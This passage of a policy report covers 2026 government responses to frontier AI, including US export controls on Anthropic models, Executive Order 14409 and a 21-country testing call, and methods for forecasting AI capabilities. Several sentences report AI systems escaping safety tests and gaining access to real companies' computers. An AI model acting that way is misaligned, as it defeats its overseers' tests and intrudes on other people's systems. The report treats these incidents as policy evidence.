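| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic |
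| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the ban | Anthropic makes commitments, and the department can reimpose controls |
| 22 September | Leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, call for mandatory testing | None |
| November | The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal publishes an essay on the dangers of advanced AI | None |

The only binding measure in this list applied to one company and lasted 18 days.

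Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) cited two unnamed sources for its report of the April meeting. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers were easy to gather because they were already in town for other meetings that day (Claims Journal, 2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), dates the meeting to 7 April, the same week as Anthropic's announcement. The warning could come so quickly partly because it needed no draft, vote or budget.

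Trump signed the screening order eight weeks after that meeting, and it was narrower than the version he had planned to sign on 21 May. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the earlier version. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he worried about America losing its technological edge. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* adds that officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which helped persuade him.

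The text he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a stage that can come well before public release. According to the order, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

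It also set a 30-day deadline for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Another provision is meant to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. These parts received less coverage than the screening, although they more directly address the shortage of people to check and repair flaws.

Some coverage overstated the order's strength. Bhutia wrote in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* that screening was now compulsory. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, welcomed Trump's recognition of the threat but said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

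Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology with more safeguards, to the public in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls requiring the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown within hours.

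The people involved gave different reasons for the directive:

- In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, which had damaged the government's trust in the company, as reported by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
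- Anthropic said the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had reviewed showed only minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It supports letting the government block unsafe models but wants a law that sets clear and fair procedures for doing so. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument. Still, neither the company nor the officials described the directive as a response to an actual attack.

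The controls ended on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reports that the government had let a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again the week before. In return for the end of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on procedures for future models. These commitments could matter more than the controls did, because they also cover models that did not exist yet. Thomas and colleagues report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

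By September the subject had widened from cyberattacks to control of AI systems themselves. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the demands in a statement by 21 countries: mandatory tests before release, assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. That body would also bring governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Norway, Australia, Spain and Singapore were among those who signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

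In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay that warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an explosion in their intelligence could threaten human survival. The party uses the journal to tell officials which ideas are acceptable, so the essay may make it safer for them to raise these risks, though it does not set policy.

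### Whether capability caused the attention

In 2026 official reactions followed a new capability, which is consistent with capability driving attention. Other possible causes are Anthropic's decision to announce Mythos Preview, lobbying by companies, AI systems breaking out of tests, and the November elections in the United States. The timing and content of each reaction help to separate these causes.

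The April meeting is the best evidence that AI capabilities drew officials' attention. They called it within days of the announcement and spoke to bankers about cyber risks in particular. The June order is also almost entirely about cybersecurity, and agencies must test what models can do to decide which ones it covers.

Attention did not depend on capability alone, however. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and OpenAI released it commercially, but none of the reactions in the table was aimed at it. Mythos Preview got some of its attention by being first, and probably got more because Anthropic said publicly that it was too dangerous to release. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the bankers might have left after their other meetings, even though the model would have been just as capable.

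Company advocacy had a clearer effect on government action than on government attention. Anthropic published a proposal for stronger government oversight when it launched Fable 5, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft that must pass inspection. According to Bhutia, OpenAI's Sam Altman had moved from supporting strict oversight to opposing pre-launch approval. Opponents of strong rules had more success in May and June, when Trump heard from technology leaders and the order became shorter, narrower and more explicit that companies could decline.

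Safety incidents explain the September statement better than they explain the April meeting. In April, the bankers heard about attacks that might happen. By September, AI systems had escaped from safety tests and gained access to real companies' computers, and the signatories cited such events as a reason for their demands. The incidents were a separate cause of attention, but they also resulted from the new capability, because a model can break into a company by accident only if it is good enough at hacking. Officials who reacted to the incidents were therefore reacting partly to capability.

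Incidents can also draw attention to existing technology. After news reports linked a teenager's suicide in 2025 to an AI companion, American legislators and regulators looked more closely at chatbots that act as friends. California then passed a law requiring the operators of such chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. A forecast of the most advanced AI capabilities would not have helped anyone predict that law.

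Worries about jobs and data centres probably explain little of the sequence in the table. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the three main demands of the 21 countries cover unemployment or electricity prices. These worries have more influence in American states and towns, where people live near the data centres. A December 2025 executive order meant to limit state AI laws still left data-centre infrastructure and child safety to the states. A count of all AI laws therefore mixes responses to several problems, most of which are unrelated to Mythos.

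American elections could explain the strong language of Sanders and of Gavin Newsom, the California governor many expect to run for president, but not why leaders in Norway, Singapore and Australia signed the same statement in September. On balance, new capabilities seem to explain the timing and subject of the American reactions from April to June, while lobbying, the government's trust in one company and later incidents explain much of their form.

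### When attention does not lead to action

Even heavy attention to AI often produces little law. Congress heard from 131 witnesses on AI in 2023 and another 102 in 2025, a year in which Stanford HAI describes federal policy as moving towards deregulation. The United States passed only 25 AI laws in the ten years to 2025, though that was more than any other G20 country. The US government has also committed relatively little money to AI. Its $20.4 billion in contracts and grants over 12 years is about a fourteenth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone.

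The states have been much more active, but legislators cut back or delayed some of the broadest measures once companies and officials worked out what compliance would involve. Colorado passed one of the first laws against discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and medical care in May 2024. A year later, legislators tried to narrow it and then postponed its main deadlines to mid-2026. Texas passed a law in 2025 after removing most of the duties that the original proposal had placed on private companies. Both cases fit the stage in Downs's account when people realise how burdensome a solution would be.

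Advances may also draw the attention of people who have no power over the problem. Since the leading developers are American, most of the 21 governments that signed the September statement cannot order a test of a frontier model before its release. They can ask for one or restrict sales at home, but when a small country restricts sales, the only effect may be that its citizens go without the model. The European Union is the exception, because its market is large and it already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess their risks.

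The United States could have made testing compulsory. In May 2026 the issue had attention, an order had been drafted and the president was ready to sign it, but the people the president listened to did not agree. Opponents needed only a few phone calls to delay the order, while supporters had to hold their coalition together for eight weeks. Anyone preparing a proposal for the next such opportunity, whether or not its date can be predicted, should therefore also prepare a weaker version and decide beforehand which parts are worth keeping if the review period is cut from 90 days to 30.

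## Extrapolating measured trends

A common way to predict when AI will reach a capability is to measure how fast AI systems have improved and assume that they will keep improving at that rate. The forecaster chooses a measure, fits a growth rate to past results, extends the trend, and translates the result into something a policymaker cares about, such as an AI system that can do a programmer's week of work without help. The arithmetic is simple, and forecasters usually disagree about what to measure, which years to fit, and what level of the measure would matter.

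### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which AISI also uses for its cyber tests. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose it because AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together, and because the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

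METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

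p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^b),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *T*, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50 per cent time horizon, because *p* is one half when *T* equals *H*. The 80 per cent time horizon is the shorter length at which *p* is 0.8.

A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time, on average, across tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. It always solved roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

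Most of the values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated older models on a larger set of tasks. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
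| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

### From a doubling time to a date

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from H₀ to

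H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Rearranging gives the time it takes to reach any chosen level *H*:

t = d × log₂(H / H₀).

METR uses this exponential form because it fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-shaped curve would allow for an eventual slowdown, but METR cannot estimate where the curve would level off because it has seen no slowdown.

According to Todd, the 80 per cent time horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026. It would have to grow 13.3-fold, or double about 3.7 times, to reach a 40-hour working week.

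| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 3 to 40 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend from 2019 | 26 months | June 2028 |
| 4 months | The rate since 2023, roughly | 15 months | July 2027 |
| 3 months | The rate since 2024, roughly | 11 months | March 2027 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's older task set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. A minister who asks when AI will be able to complete a week's work could therefore get honest answers more than a year apart.

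For distant dates, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the starting value. If the true time horizon is half the measured one, every forecast date comes one doubling time later, whereas the error from a wrong doubling time grows with every doubling. Starting values are still uncertain enough to matter. The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the bottom, a difference of 2.1 doublings, or more than eight months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

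### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses trends like this to forecast an "Automated Coder". AI reaches this milestone when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The medians of two of the group's forecasters moved earlier twice during the year:

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
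|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the change in April. They had switched to METR's new task set and added the latest models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. He based this revision on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on a measured trend. In a simple exponential model, it alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

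By August the group was looking for measures that depended less on such guesses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) name two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, which can change the predicted date enormously.

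They therefore added revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Revenue shows what customers will pay for, although it also depends on prices and competition. The group prefers coding uplift because the level that would amount to an Automated Coder is easier to estimate. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

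This method is hard to apply because nobody has a good measurement of today's uplift. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the forecast date for the Automated Coder is spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

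All three measures gave similar dates, which the group found "somewhat encouraging". But the measures are not independent forecasts, since each sets only one input to the same larger model. The individual forecasts also remained very wide. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

The forecast dates moved again in November, after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's central estimate was that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large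 by November.

The group now focused on a later milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Several extrapolations gave these dates:

| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| How far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
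| Research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

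Outsiders cannot check the main evidence for this shift. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Simple models can also give much later dates. In a February 2026 post in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used an eight-parameter model to predict that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032.

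### A trend that broke upwards

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published how well the company's models had done this since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, researchers look up the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each one, and average the results:

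L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the old line would have underestimated the new rate of progress by a factor of about seven.

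The future rate depends on what caused the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rate should fall once the company has caught up. If AI is now improving the training methods, the rate might keep rising. The break might also be partly an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, and that the test sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement explains the curve's shape, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

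General capability indices did not show the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*). Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). From 2023 to late 2025, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed while the models became far more useful. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have underestimated progress in those years and might now expect too much.

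Despite this, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits for loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica describes one of these drawbacks, which is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

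METR's finding about Anthropic raises a similar question about causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's discussion thread that was still active in November 2026, points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company had a single speed-up, so Anthropic's might come from adopting the same training methods later rather than from AI doing the company's research. A one-off speed-up would justify extending the new, faster line. If AI were speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper, and the AI Futures Project's early dates would be more plausible.

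### Counting models above a legal threshold

Extrapolation is easier to use when a law defines its threshold in the same units as the trend. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated how many models would exceed each threshold.

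They started with the total computation available for AI. One source implied growth of 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold, and they gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a median of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the next two years. They then divided the training share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Running the model 1,000 times with different assumptions gave a median and a 90 per cent interval for each year:

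| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The medians imply 22 new models above the EU's threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so a regulator with enough staff to assess 22 models a year would need to more than double its capacity by 2028.

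So far, Epoch AI's counts fit the forecast. Epoch AI found 24 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, close to the forecast's median of 23. By mid-April 2025 it had counted 30, including about two above 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace the total would reach about 55 by the end of 2025, which is above the forecast's median but inside its interval.

These are weak tests. The April count dates from the month Kumar and Manning published, and they had set the size of the largest model of 2024 to match the known figure. When they checked their method against 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within their intervals, but they had used the same years to build their forecasting model. A count at the end of 2026 would be much more informative.

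Even a correct count would not give the number of models the law covers. Kumar and Manning list several reasons, including that some models are available only in China, image generators may not qualify as general-purpose, and some companies modify someone else's model. Governments can also change the rules. Less than three weeks after the forecast appeared, the US Commerce Department announced it would rescind the Diffusion Framework.

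Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay about the same. But a model that was worrying in 2025 would drop out of the rules as larger ones appeared, even though it would be no less dangerous. With a fixed threshold, models just below the line escape the rules even as better algorithms make them more capable each year.

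### Objections and replies

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish them. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. Of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that take eight hours or more, people had completed and timed only five. *How to game the METR plot* says that just 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks of the kind companies train their models to do.

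METR responded in November by making the test harder, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). This keeps the measure usable, but each new set of tasks changes what it measures. METR's researchers concede that measurement is still becoming more difficult (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

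A more damaging objection is that benchmark tasks are unlike real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass one popular benchmark's automatic tests. In the November update, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

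Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR time horizons. At 80 per cent success, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models of September 2026, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

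Naam finds that the 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work is widening, which means that AI is improving more slowly on real work and a fixed correction to the benchmark trend will not work. If the gap stayed constant, forecasters could correct for it by assuming that real work lags the benchmark by five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Naam's critics reply that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could distort the comparison a great deal. If 15 per cent of the tasks people give an AI are impossible, it has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach an 80 per cent success rate. Naam's data cover only a few months, so his estimate of the slower trend is much less certain than the existence of a large gap.

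Forecasters also cannot predict a break from past trends alone, but they can notice one early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Forecasters who recognise a break must still decide how much weight to give it. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and those forecasts were too slow.

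### Threats, tools and attention

For threats, extrapolation works best in fields with frequent tests, such as cybersecurity. Attackers can tolerate failures, so the 50 per cent time horizon is a reasonable guide to when a threat becomes possible. New evidence showed that AISI's cyber trends and the AI Futures Project's dates were both too late, so someone preparing for a threat should plan around the fastest doubling time that the data support. In the earlier example, that means being ready by March 2027 rather than June 2028. Biology is harder to forecast because researchers have run too few comparable laboratory trials to fit a trend.

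Time horizons at 50 or 80 per cent reliability are too optimistic a guide to when tools of governance will be ready. Suppose that a model has a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours and an 80 per cent time horizon of 3 hours. The logistic curve through these two points gives a 99 per cent time horizon of about four minutes. Raising that to 16 hours would take eight doublings, or 32 months at a four-month doubling time. The calculation is only illustrative, since METR does not publish 99 per cent time horizons and says that measuring them would require many more tasks. But a treaty inspector or a hospital needs that level of reliability, and the work may also require judgement that current tests hardly measure. Governments should use trials of the tool itself to estimate when it will be ready.

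Measured trends are a poor guide to when people will pay attention, since ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 both drew wide attention without being large advances in capability. But the charts can also attract attention. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the technology world as closely following METR's latest update. Two months later, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, explained METR's chart to general readers. A sharp jump on a famous chart may therefore draw officials' attention even if the underlying measurement is unreliable.

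## Asking experts and skilled forecasters

Researchers ask people for their judgement on questions where trends are of little use. No trend could have shown when AI would first solve a famous mathematics problem, because it had solved none until 2026. Trends are also of little use for predicting harms that depend on criminals as much as on AI. A survey collects answers from many specialists at one time. In a forecasting tournament, participants answer a fixed set of questions over weeks or months, often after debating them, and the organisers score the answers. A standing panel answers new questions regularly for years, so its organisers can see who was right and who changed their mind.

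### How organisers combine and score answers

Organisers usually combine forecasts by taking the median. If three experts give an event a 5, 10 and 60 per cent chance, the median is 10 per cent and the average is 25 per cent. Neither figure shows that one expert thinks the event likely, so a good report also gives the spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the simple median performed well in many settings. The median performs well because people's errors partly cancel out, which cannot happen if everyone errs in the same direction.

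Answers to questions about dates need extra analysis. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks each of them for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves into one. Many curves fit three points, and merging them also requires judgement, so the published median year depends partly on the analysts' choices.

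Once the outcome is known, organisers can score a forecast. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Their score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Someone who had said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

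The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain it will happen. Even good forecasters sometimes score badly on a single question, because unlikely events happen, so organisers average over many questions.

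### A mathematics forecast that was 28 years too late

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that in December 2024 their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, about 30 years away. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow 21 months later, in September 2026. On 20 November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, used the company's internal Claude models to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

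Other groups were closer but still expected a long wait:

| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% chance by about 2054 |
| 17 forecasters on Metaculus, on a question opened in October 2024 | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

Metaculus' figures come from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). The expert panel is LEAP, the subject of Murphy and colleagues' paper. The panel's figure for 2030 comes from a summary by Victoria Bazir.

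LEAP's question includes problems that AI "substantially" helps people to solve, while Metaculus requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Metaculus question could therefore stay open long after mathematicians accept the result. A median year is hard to score by itself. Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have given the event some chance by 2026, and that chance cannot be worked out from the median.

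Disagreement among experts was a warning that the median might be far off. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI more than an 81 per cent chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30 per cent. According to Todd, few people predicted the result, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". But when many people make public predictions, some will be right by luck, so one success is weak evidence of whom to trust next time.

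Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field. If that happened here, the forecasts were still far too pessimistic. The choice of experts is a more likely problem, because publishing a paper on machine learning does not make someone good at judging how hard a mathematics problem is or at estimating the probability of events decades away.

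### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion and rewards for both accuracy and persuasion, which gave participants a reason to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts.

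By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group gave to what AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
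| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

The same general advances in language models raised all four results, so these four misses are closer to one error about AI than to four separate ones. The error was still large, and it was larger among the people chosen for their forecasting record.

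The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not biased towards slow change in general. Specialists predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

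Individual forecasters, however, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not enough to beat the trend rule. FRI points out that many questions involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors simple rules. Still, someone who asks experts about a quantity with a clear trend should check that their answers improve on simply extending the trend.

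FRI had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term views to trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so governments cannot yet use short-term forecasting records to settle disagreements about long-term AI risks.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

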